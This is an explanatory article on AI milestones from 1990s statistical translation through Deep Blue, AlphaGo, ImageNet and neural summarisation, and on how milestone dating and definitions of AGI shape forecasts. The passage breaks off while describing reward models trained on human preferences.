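# AI milestones from the 1990s to large language models, and what they imply about the time to AGI

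## Where AI stood in 1990 and how its progress can be dated

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, translating a letter or recognising a face. In 1990, AI programs could keep up a scripted chat and translate simple sentences, mostly badly. By 2026, general-purpose language models could write prose, draw, program and prove theorems. Many people have used that history to estimate how long it will take to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Their answers range from "already here" to centuries away, partly because they disagree about the technology and partly because they are estimating dates for different things.

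### The end of the expert-systems boom

In 1990 AI's best-known product was the expert system, and its market was collapsing. An expert system is a program that applies hand-written rules ("if these conditions hold, conclude this") to reproduce a specialist's decisions. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, a firm's "knowledge engineer" built one by interviewing a specialist, writing candidate rules and running them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the specialist what to change. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the method's chief promoter, held that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional.

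The showpiece expert system was XCON, which turned customers' orders at the computer maker DEC into instructions for the factory. Its first release had 480 rules, and DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. By 1989, though, DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Firms that had bought the technology to replace scarce experts had to hire other scarce experts to maintain it, and few could afford to. Relational databases came out of similar laboratories at about the same time, also through start-ups with university ties, and they became standard in business. A change of mood among investors therefore can't fully explain what happened to expert systems.

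Public funding fell too. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had returned to AI in 1983, assuming that existing methods would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. At the end of 1987 it abandoned its flagship AI project, a self-driving land vehicle, and later shifted its computing work towards numerical supercomputers. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, adds that grants became harder to get and that attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. Ted Senator concludes in *Implications for AI Research* that a bust hurts research funding as well as commercial investment.

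People call this period the "AI winter", which overstates the decline a little. Universities kept teaching the subject, and in South Korea funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Still, a measure of progress that starts in 1990 begins with a decade of shrinking funding and attention, at least in the United States and Britain. The pace of the 1990s is therefore a poor guide to the pace of a well-funded field.

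### From hand-written rules to counted words

Language was especially hard for the rule-writers. A standard classroom example pairs "Time flies like an arrow" with "Fruit flies like a banana". The sentences look alike, but "flies" is a verb in the first and part of a noun in the second, and a reader can tell only by knowing that fruit flies exist and time flies don't. Most researchers concluded that a program would need an enormous store of background knowledge. Doug Lenat started the Cyc project in 1983 to write one by hand. He estimated that the work would take about 2,000 person-years, but Cyc never became the system he hoped for.

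Meanwhile, a speech-recognition group at IBM under Fred Jelinek had instead built a program that resolved ambiguous sounds by choosing the word that most often followed the preceding words in a large body of text. Machine-readable text was hard to find before the web. The group's best source was 100 million words of legal documents, which IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case.

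In 1990 IBM researchers, Jelinek among them, applied the same idea to translation. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, treated a French sentence *T* as if a translator had produced it from some unknown English sentence *S*, and looked for the *S* that was most probable given *T*. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\Pr(S\mid T)=\frac{\Pr(S)\,\Pr(T\mid S)}{\Pr(T)}$$

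Because the French sentence is fixed, the denominator doesn't matter, and the task is to find the English sentence that maximizes the product in the numerator. The first factor, Pr(*S*), measures how likely the sentence is as English. The second, Pr(*T* | *S*), measures how likely a translator is to turn that English sentence into this French one. Roughly speaking, the second factor helps choose the English words and the first helps order them.

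The first factor comes from a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the next word. The probability of a whole sentence is the probability of its first word, times that of the second given the first, and so on. A long sequence of words almost never occurs twice in any collection of text, so the IBM group used a "trigram" model, which considers only the two preceding words. It estimates the probability of "very" after "thank you" from how often "very" follows "thank you" in the collection. To test this crude model, the group scrambled the words of 38 short English sentences and had the model find the most probable order. It restored 24 sentences exactly and put another 8 in an order that preserved their meaning.

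The group estimated the second factor from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which the law requires in both English and French. Nobody had marked which words matched, so the program began by treating every pairing as equally likely. It then worked out which pairings best explained the sentences, revised its probabilities and repeated the process. It learned that "not" usually yields two French words, *ne* and *pas*. It also gave "hear" a 99% chance of becoming *bravo*, because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!" No linguist would have written that rule, which would be wrong almost anywhere outside a parliament.

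On 73 new French sentences, with an English vocabulary of 1,000 words, the system matched the official translation exactly in 5% of cases and produced something the researchers themselves judged reasonable in 48%. One of them also corrected the faulty output by hand, which took 776 keystrokes, about 60% fewer than the 1,916 needed to type all the translations from scratch. This comparison counts only typing, not the rest of a translator's work.

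The approach was attractive because the group expected it to improve with more data, without anyone writing more rules. The group had used about 1% of its data for the translation model and 10% for the language model. By about 1992, Communications of the ACM reports, statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language research.

### The techniques behind the later histories

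The word-counting model let a program rank sentences by plausibility without any grammar. Brown and colleagues acknowledged the faults of their translation system. It treated "tall", "taller" and "tallest" as three unrelated items, and it couldn't let several words jointly produce one word of the translation. A model with a two-word memory also can't use anything said earlier in the sentence. Much of the later work can be read as repairing these faults.

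The repairs all rest on the neural network. A network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights. It adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple function to the next layer, and the last layer gives the answer. Frank Rosenblatt built such a machine in the late 1950s, with a 400-pixel camera and a single layer of 512 adjustable weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little one layer could do, and by the 1980s the major AI textbooks had dropped the subject. Extra layers remove the limitation, but they make it harder to work out which weights caused a wrong answer. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented a solution called backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output, calculates backwards through the layers how much each weight contributed,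 and adjusts every weight slightly. This made it practical to train networks of several layers from examples. Bell Labs' network for reading handwritten digits went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996, but neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s.

Word vectors let a program apply what it learns about one word, such as "tall", to related words, such as "taller". The program represents each word by a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers instead of treating it as a separate symbol, and training adjusts the lists until words that appear in similar surroundings have similar numbers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, dates the best-known version, Google's Word2Vec, to October 2013.

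The encoder-decoder network followed in 2014. Its encoder takes in a sentence word by word and turns it into a list of numbers. Its decoder then produces the output one word at a time, using that list and the words already produced. All the weights train together on pairs of inputs and outputs, so the separate tables of the IBM system are no longer needed. Researchers could now train a single network to turn one text into another, for example to translate sentences or summarize articles. But squeezing a long sentence into one fixed-length list loses detail. A translation system of September 2014 added "attention", which lets the decoder draw on every position of the input at each step and give more weight to the positions that matter for the next word.

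In June 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, which keeps attention but does not read text one word at a time. For each word, the network computes how relevant every other word in view is, turns those scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the words' vectors in those proportions. It repeats this through a stack of layers. Information can pass directly between words hundreds of places apart. During training, the calculations for all positions can run at the same time, which suits modern chips. This made it practical to train much larger models on much more text.

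The last technique, pretraining, uses raw text, which is plentiful, whereas translated sentence pairs and hand-labelled texts are scarce. A pretrained model first learns to predict the next word or a hidden word in raw text, then gets a smaller amount of training on a particular task. Three systems established the method in 2018: ELMo in February, OpenAI's first GPT model in June and Google's BERT in October. Pretraining allowed researchers to reuse one model for many tasks. Models that predict the next word estimate the same probability that IBM estimated from word counts in 1990, but they use far more of the preceding text than the two words IBM used.

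### The growth of training compute

These methods improve with scale, which is usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute grew slowly before about 2010. Brown and colleagues estimated in 1990 that computers had become five orders of magnitude faster since 1950, or twice as fast about every two and a half years. Computer speed is only a rough proxy for training compute, but a laboratory with a flat budget could hardly have increased its training compute much faster.

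Training compute has grown much faster since 2010. Epoch AI estimates, from 428 notable models, that it has grown 4.4-fold a year. The regression on the same page gives 4.7-fold, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 5.2, so the difference is too small to matter. Either rate means a doubling in less than six months. For the largest language models since 2020, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives five-fold a year, a doubling every 5.2 months.

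The database's first entry from 2010 is a small image-recognition network from the University of Montreal, which took about 3.5 × 10^14 operations to train. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. A chip that performs a trillion operations a second would need about six minutes to train the Montreal network and some 16 million years to train Grok 4.

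A line joining the two end points gives growth of about 6.3-fold a year, well above the fitted trend, because it compares a small experiment with the largest run on record. The data also vary widely around the trend. Language models in the database from September 2018 alone differ more than 40,000-fold.

Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Together, these roughly account for the five-fold annual growth in compute. Growth can continue at this rate only while somebody is willing to keep multiplying the budget.

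### Three dates for one task

To measure what AI can do, rather than the compute that goes into it, we have to decide when a machine became able to do a given task. There are at least three defensible ways to decide this.

The first demonstration is the first published system that does the task, however badly. Routine use begins when ordinary people or firms rely on the system without its makers' help. Human parity means performance equal to people's on a stated test, so a date for human parity is meaningful only if the test is named.

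In speech transcription, for example, IBM had a system by 1984 that could reliably transcribe sentences from a 5,000-word vocabulary, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. This can count as the first demonstration of large-vocabulary dictation, though a looser definition of the task would include the smaller systems of the 1970s. Routine use came about fifteen years later, at the end of the 1990s, when Dragon NaturallySpeaking and similar products delivered usable transcription on home computers, according to Communications of the ACM. The basic method did not change in that time. Human parity has no single date, because a program may equal a typist at transcribing one person reading aloud in a quiet room and still fail on a noisy telephone call between strangers.

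A first demonstration is weak evidence about what follows. Machine translation was first demonstrated in 1954, on 49 selected Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words. In 1990, IBM's statistical system still failed on half its test sentences. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a 1971 program that conversed about a simulated table of toy blocks, impressed a generation of students. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program never worked reliably, even in its tiny world.

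The other two stages, parity with humans and routine use, also come in no fixed order. People found dictation software useful long before anyone could claim that it equalled a human typist. IBM's Watson reached parity first. In 2011 it beat human champions on the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, which is parity or better on a named test but not evidence of routine use. A history that dates one field by its first demonstration and another by its arrival in people's homes will find differences in speed that come entirely from the choice of milestone.

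### What would count as AGI

The same problem is much larger for AGI. "Roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do" is precise enough to name the subject but too loose to settle whether AGI has arrived, so forecasters have narrowed it in different ways.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research institute RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), defines AGI as systems able to perform most economically valuable work, across a wide range of domains, at or above human level. The researchers describe this definition as similar to the one in OpenAI's founding charter. Because it requires only "most" such work, a system could qualify while failing at many jobs. Language models drafted most of the report's text, which the researchers checked and revised.

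In AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is stricter than the RAND definition, which allows exceptions and has no cost condition. The surveys also ask about the full automation of labour, which Sarma and colleagues interpret as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Other forecasters list specific tests that a system must pass, and some of those lists include robotics tasks.

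Suppose a future program can do nine-tenths of office work as well as the people who now do it, but costs more than they do for some tasks, and most firms haven't yet adopted it. AGI would have arrived by the RAND definition. HLMI would not have, because the program fails at some tasks and costs too much for others, and the full automation of labour could still be decades away. Forecasters who predicted very different years for these three milestones could therefore all be right.

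The question "How many years to AGI?" has no fixed endpoint until AGI is defined. A definition has to specify the share of tasks a system must perform, the standard of performance, whether cost counts, whether physical work counts, and whether the date is that of the first capable system or of its general use. These choices can outweigh everything else in a forecast. In one survey of AI researchers, the median dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and for the full automation of labour were 69 years apart. People can still disagree about the timing after they settle on a definition. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

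## Chess, Go and image recognition

Board games avoid much of this trouble with definitions. They have fixed rules and clear results, and serious players have ratings, so it is fairly easy to check whether a machine plays as well as the best person. Image recognition got a comparable test in 2010, when an annual contest began scoring programs on a fixed set of photographs.

### Deep Blue

A chess program chooses its move by looking ahead. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on, which produces a branching tree of positions. At some depth it has to stop and score the positions it has reached. It then works backwards through the tree, assuming that each player always picks their best move. The program therefore needs speed to search many positions, and it needs an evaluation function, which is a formula that turns a position into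 a number.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue grew out of earlier machines at Carnegie Mellon University, one of which became the first to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, in 1988 (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, *Deep Blue*, 2001). Deep Blue lost its first match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 4–2 in February 1996 and won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997.

The 1997 version of Deep Blue had 480 chips built only to play chess. In its longer searches during the match, it examined an average of 126 million positions a second, with a peak of 330 million. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, estimates that a human player examines about two a second. In three minutes, Deep Blue could search every line of play to a depth of about 12 moves, counting each side's moves separately, and it searched forcing sequences further.

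The new machine was faster than the 1996 one, but its designers had spent most of the time between the matches on the evaluation function, which added up values for about 8,000 patterns, from a single piece on a particular square to the safety of the king. The team created and tuned most of these by hand, with advice from grandmasters, and used automatic tools for a few. For example, a rook was worth more on a column that its own pawns didn't block. If a pawn was in the way but might leave the column by capturing an enemy pawn, the rook got about half the bonus. Campbell and colleagues say that this feature was critical in the second game against Kasparov. Deep Blue resembled the expert systems of the 1980s in its reliance on hand-coded knowledge.

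### Why the method failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. A game with about *b* legal moves per turn and a length of *d* turns has roughly *b*^*d* possible sequences of play. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, give *b* ≈ 35 and *d* ≈ 80 for chess, and *b* ≈ 250 and *d* ≈ 150 for Go:

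$$35^{80}\approx 10^{123}\qquad\qquad 250^{150}\approx 10^{360}$$

No computer can search the full game tree of chess or Go, so the total number of possible games doesn't by itself explain why computers mastered chess first. Branching does matter at shallow depths, since looking four moves ahead means about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. But faster hardware could eventually have made up a good part of that difference.

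The evaluation function was a worse problem. In chess, counting the pieces gives a fair idea of who is ahead. In Go all the stones are alike, and the value of a group depends on whether it will survive fights that may come much later. Strong players judge this by eye and can't explain how, so Go programmers had no list of rules to copy, while Deep Blue's designers could ask a grandmaster what a rook was worth on an open column. HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* had predicted that a program would beat the world champion in 2035, because programmers couldn't extract this knowledge from experts.

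Shortly after Deep Blue's victory in 1997, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told a journalist that it might take a hundred years, or even longer, for a computer to beat humans at Go. It took 19 years, and Hut told the same journalist in 2016 that he had been "way off", in a New York Times column reprinted by the Deccan Herald. He had based his prediction on the claim that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of study. That may well have been true, but it was evidence only of how good the programs were in 1997, not of how fast they were improving or what researchers hadn't yet tried on a large scale.

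Some of the ideas that later worked in Go were already around in the 1990s. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) lists a 1997 experiment in which a Go program learned by playing against itself, and a 1999 experiment that used a neural network to narrow down the moves to consider. Nobody had yet tried these ideas at anything near the scale that later succeeded.

The next big step came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, the program plays the game out to the end many times, using quick and partly random moves, and counts how often each side wins. It spends more of its later playouts on the moves that have done well so far. This method needs no expert's formula for scoring positions, and it took Go programs to strong amateur level. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), they then stayed around that level for years, and experts thought even grandmaster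 play was at least a decade off.

### ImageNet

Go programs lacked a way to judge a visual pattern without rules, and researchers in image recognition found one. ImageNet, released in 2009, is a large collection of labelled photographs. In the contest based on it, a program makes five guesses about each photograph from a list of 1,000 categories. It scores an error only if all five guesses are wrong, so the measure is called the "top-5 error".

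The best program had a top-5 error of 28.2% in 2010 and about 26% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won with 15.3%. AlexNet was a convolutional network, a neural network that applies the same small set of weights to every patch of the picture, so it can detect a feature wherever it appears. It learned its features from the photographs, whereas earlier programs had mostly relied on features that people designed, such as measures of texture or shape. Its makers concluded that deeper networks would do better, given enough computing power. Deeper networks cut the error to 6.7% in 2014, and in February 2015 a Microsoft team reported 4.94%, just below the 5.1% usually given for humans. By December Microsoft had reached 3.6%.

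The human figure comes from one person. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) recounts that two annotators learned many of the categories and practised on a few hundred images. The better one then labelled 1,500 test images and got 5.1% wrong. Karpathy, who built the web page for the exercise, notes on that page that this took "a lot of training". With only 1,500 images, the figure has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way. The February 2015 result beat the human figure by 0.16 points, well within that margin, while December's result beat it by more than the margin.

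The labels used to score these programs also contain errors. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a comparison of people and machines on five kinds of task, reports that about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. If that rate holds for the test images, a program with a 3.6% error rate must be matching some of the wrong labels.

People and programs also failed on different pictures. People mixed up breeds of dog or forgot that a category was on the list. The Microsoft program failed more often where the answer depended on context. So the 5.1% partly measures how well someone can memorise 1,000 category names, many of them obscure. We can't infer from it how an average person would do, let alone conclude that the program understood a scene as well as a person does.

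### AlphaGo

Methods from image processing helped computers play Go. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fed the Go board to a convolutional network as if it were a 19 × 19 picture. In 2007 one writer had suggested the reverse, that methods for judging Go positions might be useful for processing images.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's "policy network" on 30 million positions from games on an internet server, to predict the move that a strong human player had made. It was right 57% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier system. A copy of this network then played against older versions of itself, and DeepMind adjusted its weights to favour moves that led to wins. Finally, DeepMind trained a "value network" to estimate from a position alone who would win. When trained on positions from human games, this network memorised the results instead of learning to evaluate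 new positions, because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same outcome. DeepMind fixed this by using 30 million positions from self-play, each from a different game.

AlphaGo, the finished program, used both networks to guide Monte Carlo tree search. At each position *s* in the tree it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+u(s,a),\qquad u(s,a)\propto\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

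*Q* is the move's average result in the search so far, *P* is the probability the policy network gives it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore tries moves with a high *P* early, but returns to them less often unless their results are good. When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout. Either method worked alone, but the even mixture won at least 95% of games against the other variants.

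The policy network trained only on human games worked better inside the search than the version strengthened by self-play. The DeepMind team guessed that people consider a wider variety of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrates on a single best one.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in Seoul.

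Silver and colleagues note that AlphaGo, in its match with Fan Hui, evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) estimates that AlphaGo nevertheless used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. Together, these rough figures mean that AlphaGo used millions of times more computation on each position. The extra hardware would have been of limited help to a chess-style program, but it became very useful once it could run a learned evaluation.

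### Measuring the time from beginner to champion

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has estimated how long machines took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans. Its estimates are about 49 years for chess, over 30 for Go, about 20 for the video game StarCraft and 3 for ImageNet. Each figure depends heavily on the chosen start and end points.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) measures a period of 49 years. It starts in 1957, with a program rated about 800 on the standard Elo scale, which is a beginner's rating, and ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and passed the highest rating any human has held. The 1957 rating comes from a chart whose sources AI Impacts couldn't find. Another unsourced chart has a machine above 1,000 in about 1950, and starting there would lengthen the period to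 about 56 years. Ending with Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov would shorten it to 40 years, but AI Impacts doesn't use that date because winning one six-game match doesn't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

The starting date for the Go figure is unclear. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found estimates that put programs above beginner level by 1987, but no date for when they passed it. The first Go program dates from 1968, so the interval could be from 30 to 49 years, and the upper end would equal the interval for chess.

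Grace's timeline ends in 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. A short match proves little, so she also compares two versions of the program. A version from October 2017 beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should win more than half. Odds multiply under the Elo model, so at exactly 11% the October version's odds would be 89/11 × 11/89 = 1, an even contest. This depends on an advantage over another program carrying over to human opponents, which seems plausible here but isn't guaranteed.

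StarCraft is a game of war and economy in which both players act at once and can't see most of what the other is doing. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) counts about 20 years, from 1998 to December 2018. The start date is based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a leading professional, 5–0. MaNa ranked about 13th on that year's professional circuit, and the result depends partly on how fast the program may issue commands. AlphaStar also played StarCraft II, a sequel to the 1998 game. Ten months later, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019), DeepMind claimed that AlphaStar could defeat 99.8% of human players, which left some people ahead of it. The 20 years therefore cover the time to reach a high professional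 level, and surpassing the best human took longer.

The ImageNet interval is the shortest and probably the most sensitive to definitions. AI Impacts set its beginner level by having five people try the task without training. They got between 74% and 89% right, and AlexNet exceeded their median of 81% in 2012. The interval grows to four years if the weakest of the five is the standard, because the 2011 winner already met it, and shrinks to two years or less if the strongest is, because AlexNet fell short. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* instead defines beginner level as twice the human error rate and superhuman level as half of it, which gives an interval of four years, from 2013 to 2017.

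The chess figure also uses the best player in history as its upper end, while the ImageNet figure uses one person after some practice. If AI Impacts had measured chess only up to the level of a keen amateur, the figure would have been well under 49 years.

### What the victories showed about general ability

The journalist who interviewed Hut wrote in 1997 that a computer victory over a Go champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing", but no longer thought so in 2016. This change of mind was reasonable, though it can look like moving the goalposts. The original claim assumed that only something like general human intuition could play Go well, and AlphaGo showed that this was false.

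Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist quoted in the 2016 column, said that AlphaGo recognised patterns on Go boards and couldn't generalise even to similar games with different rules. It also needed millions of examples, while people seem to need a few. DeepMind's next programs addressed some of these limits. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, learned without any human games. After its full 40 days of training, it was far stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero then used one learning algorithm to reach superhuman play in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but it needed a separate training run for each game. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) adds that AlphaGo Zero couldn't learn the rules or the technique of tree search, both of which people can learn, so its designers had to supply them.

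The methods became more general much faster than any single program did. Deep Blue's knowledge of chess was built into its chips, and its designers couldn't add a new pattern without making new chips, let alone use the machine for Go. Other chess programs kept improving, and by July 2020 the best had a rating of 3558, over 600 points above any human. Monte Carlo tree search spread from Go to planning and scheduling, and convolutional networks went from photographs to Go within four years of AlexNet. How much human work it takes to apply a method to a new task is probably a better guide to the time to AGI than the list of champions the method has beaten.

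### The three dates for each task

Ordinary people were using chess programs well before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The Spectator (1997) observed that enthusiasts could already play a chess computer at any time. Go programs were on sale by 2002, when ChessBase's *Forget chess* discussed one, though they were still far below professional strength. Programs could be useful to weaker players, and so come into routine use, before they matched professionals. Since 2016 professionals have used Go programs too, studying AlphaGo's games for new ideas.

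Image recognition is harder to put a date on than chess or Go because the task keeps changing. The cheque-reading network of 1996 was in use long before any program could sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

| Task | First demonstration | Routine use | Human parity, and the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, first complete program | By 1997, as an opponent for amateurs | 1997, match with Kasparov; 2006, highest rating |
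| Go | 1968 | By 2002, as an opponent for amateurs; after 2016, for study by professionals | 2016, match with Lee Sedol; 2017, match with Ke Jie |
| Image recognition | By 1996 for digits; 2010 for ImageNet's categories | 1996 for digits on cheques; later for photographs | 2015, ImageNet top-5 error against one trained person |
| StarCraft | About 1998 | 1998, as the game's built-in opponent, which can see hidden information | 2018, match with one leading professional |

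## Summarising text

Summaries are harder to score than chess games or ImageNet classifications, because two good summaries of the same article may share hardly any words. Researchers therefore needed a way to tell good summaries from bad ones, as well as programs to write them. For about fifteen years they relied mostly on counting the words a program's summary shared with one written by a person, but these counts eventually stopped matching readers' preferences. The date at which machines caught up with people also depends heavily on who wrote the summaries used for comparison.

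### Copying sentences and writing new ones

Take this invented news item:

> The town's only bridge closed on Monday after engineers found cracks in two of its supports. It carries about 9,000 cars a day. A baker on the far bank lost half her customers by noon. The council expects repairs to take six weeks.

An extractive summariser chooses sentences and copies them unchanged. It might keep the first and last sentences, a total of 24 words. An abstractive summariser writes new sentences, such as "Cracked supports will keep the town's only bridge closed for about six weeks", which gives the same information in 13 words. If the extractive program picks the second sentence without the first, readers can't tell what "it" refers to. The abstractive program can make a worse mistake, such as writing that the bridge collapsed.

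Extraction came first, since the program doesn't have to write new sentences. The lecture notes *Processing of large document collections* (Ahonen-Myka, 2006) describe the method Hans Peter Luhn published in 1958. Luhn's program counted how often each word appeared in a document and set aside the very common and the rare ones. It then looked for clusters of the remaining "significant" words, and scored each cluster by squaring the number of significant words and dividing by the cluster's length in words. An eight-word cluster with five significant words scores 25/8, or about 3.1. The sentences with the highest-scoring clusters became the summary. In 1969 H. P. Edmundson added three more clues: set phrases, words from the title and the sentence's position. Position turned out to be the best single clue and word frequency the worst.

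Luhn and Edmundson set their scoring rules by hand. Kupiec, Pedersen and Chen (1995), in *A Trainable Document Summarizer*, had a program learn them from 188 technical articles for which professionals had written abstracts. An average article had 86 sentences and an average abstract had three. The team first matched the sentences of each abstract to the article sentences behind them. The program then measured how often various features appeared in those sentences and how often they appeared in general. For a new sentence *s* with features *F*₁ to *F*ₖ, it estimated the probability that *s* belongs in the summary *S*:

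$$P(s\in S\mid F_1,\dots,F_k)\approx P(s\in S)\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{P(F_j\mid s\in S)}{P(F_j)}$$

This uses Bayes' theorem, as IBM's translation system did. With three summary sentences in 86, the starting probability is about 3.5%. Suppose that summary sentences are twice as likely as the article's sentences overall to open a paragraph, and six times as likely to contain a phrase such as "in conclusion". A sentence with both features then has a probability of 3.5% × 2 × 6, or about 42%. The formula wrongly assumes that the features are independent, but the program only has to rank the sentences.

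Ahonen-Myka reports that the program found 44% of the sentences it could have found when it used the best set of features (position in the paragraph, set phrases and sentence length). Taking the article's opening sentences found 24%. So the program learned something useful about technical articles without understanding their content.

### ROUGE and the first three sentences

From 2001 to 2007 the US standards agency NIST ran the Document Understanding Conferences, where research groups summarised the same sets of news articles. NIST's assessors wrote their own summaries and compared the programs' output with them, which took a lot of time. In 2004 Chin-Yew Lin published an automatic substitute called ROUGE. It counts how many of the words, or short sequences of *n* words, in a human "reference" summary also appear in the program's summary:

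$$\text{ROUGE-}n=\frac{\text{sequences of }n\text{ words in the reference that the program's summary shares}}{\text{all sequences of }n\text{ words in the reference}}$$

Suppose the reference is "the bridge will be closed for six weeks", and one program writes "the bridge will be shut for six weeks". It shares seven of the eight words, so its ROUGE-1 score is 7/8, or 0.88. It shares five of the seven word pairs, so its ROUGE-2 score is 5/7, or 0.71. A second program writes "the bridge will be closed for six days", which is false. It also shares seven of the eight words, so its ROUGE-1 score is the same, but it shares six of the seven word pairs, so its ROUGE-2 score is higher, at 0.86.

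Researchers accepted this weakness because ROUGE was cheap and, averaged over many articles, roughly followed human judgement for the programs of the time.

The other embarrassing result came from summarising single news articles in 100 words, a task in the 2001 and 2002 contests. No program did significantly better than copying the first 100 words, and NIST then dropped the task. Later researchers compared their programs with a similar rule, copying the first three sentences, which they called "lead-3". Such rules work because journalists put the main facts at the top. They work much less well on other kinds of text, as the 1995 work on technical articles had already shown, so much of the apparent difficulty of beating them came from testing on news.

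### Neural summarisers

Neural networks needed far more than 188 examples, so researchers collected existing text that resembled summaries. In 2015 Alexander Rush and colleagues trained an encoder-decoder network with attention on about four million news stories to produce each story's headline from its first sentence. This was abstractive summarisation, but of only one sentence at a time.

For longer summaries, most groups turned to a dataset known as CNN/DailyMail, which treats the bullet points beside a news article as its summary. Networks trained on it tended to replace unusual names with commoner ones and to repeat themselves. Abigail See and colleagues (2017) addressed the first problem by letting the network copy. At each step it computes a number *p* between 0 and 1 and gives the word *w* the probability

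$$P(w)=p\,P_{\text{vocab}}(w)+(1-p)\sum_{i:\,w_i=w}a_i$$

The first term is the usual probability of writing *w* from the network's vocabulary. The second sums the attention *a*ᵢ that the network pays to each place in the article where *w* occurs. A surname outside the vocabulary can therefore still appear in the summary. To reduce repetition, See's team also penalised the network for attending again to places it had already covered. The system scored 39.5 on ROUGE-1 (here out of 100), and lead-3 scored 40.3.

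Google's PEGASUS (2019) combined the transformer with pretraining designed for summarising. Its developers removed the sentences that shared the most words with the rest of each document, and trained the network to generate them. They then trained it further on pairs of articles and summaries, and reported that human raters scored its summaries as highly as the reference summaries on several datasets.

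This was an early claim of human parity, but the reference summaries were a weak standard. One of the datasets, XSum, uses the opening sentence of a BBC article as the summary and the rest as the text to summarise. The opening may state facts that appear nowhere else, so a network trained on such pairs learns to add facts that aren't in the text. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had annotators check summaries of 100 XSum articles. On a scale from 0 to 1, PEGASUS scored 0.57 for faithfulness to the article, and the reference summaries scored 0.37. An OpenAI model scored 0.97 without any examples, but 0.77 when given five of the reference summaries to imitate.

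### Training on human preferences

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained a model on what readers preferred. They used posts from the discussion site Reddit, where people often add a short summary of their own post. After filtering, they had 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or parts of words).

The team started with a pretrained language model and trained it to imitate the posters' summaries. Paid labellers then compared two candidate summaries of each post and picked the better one. The published data contain 64,832 of these comparisons. On a sample, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

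Next, a second network, the reward model, learned to predict the labellers' choices. It gives a summary *y* of post *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a labeller will prefer the first:

$$P(y_0\text{ preferred to }y_1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y_0)-r(x,y_1)]}}$$

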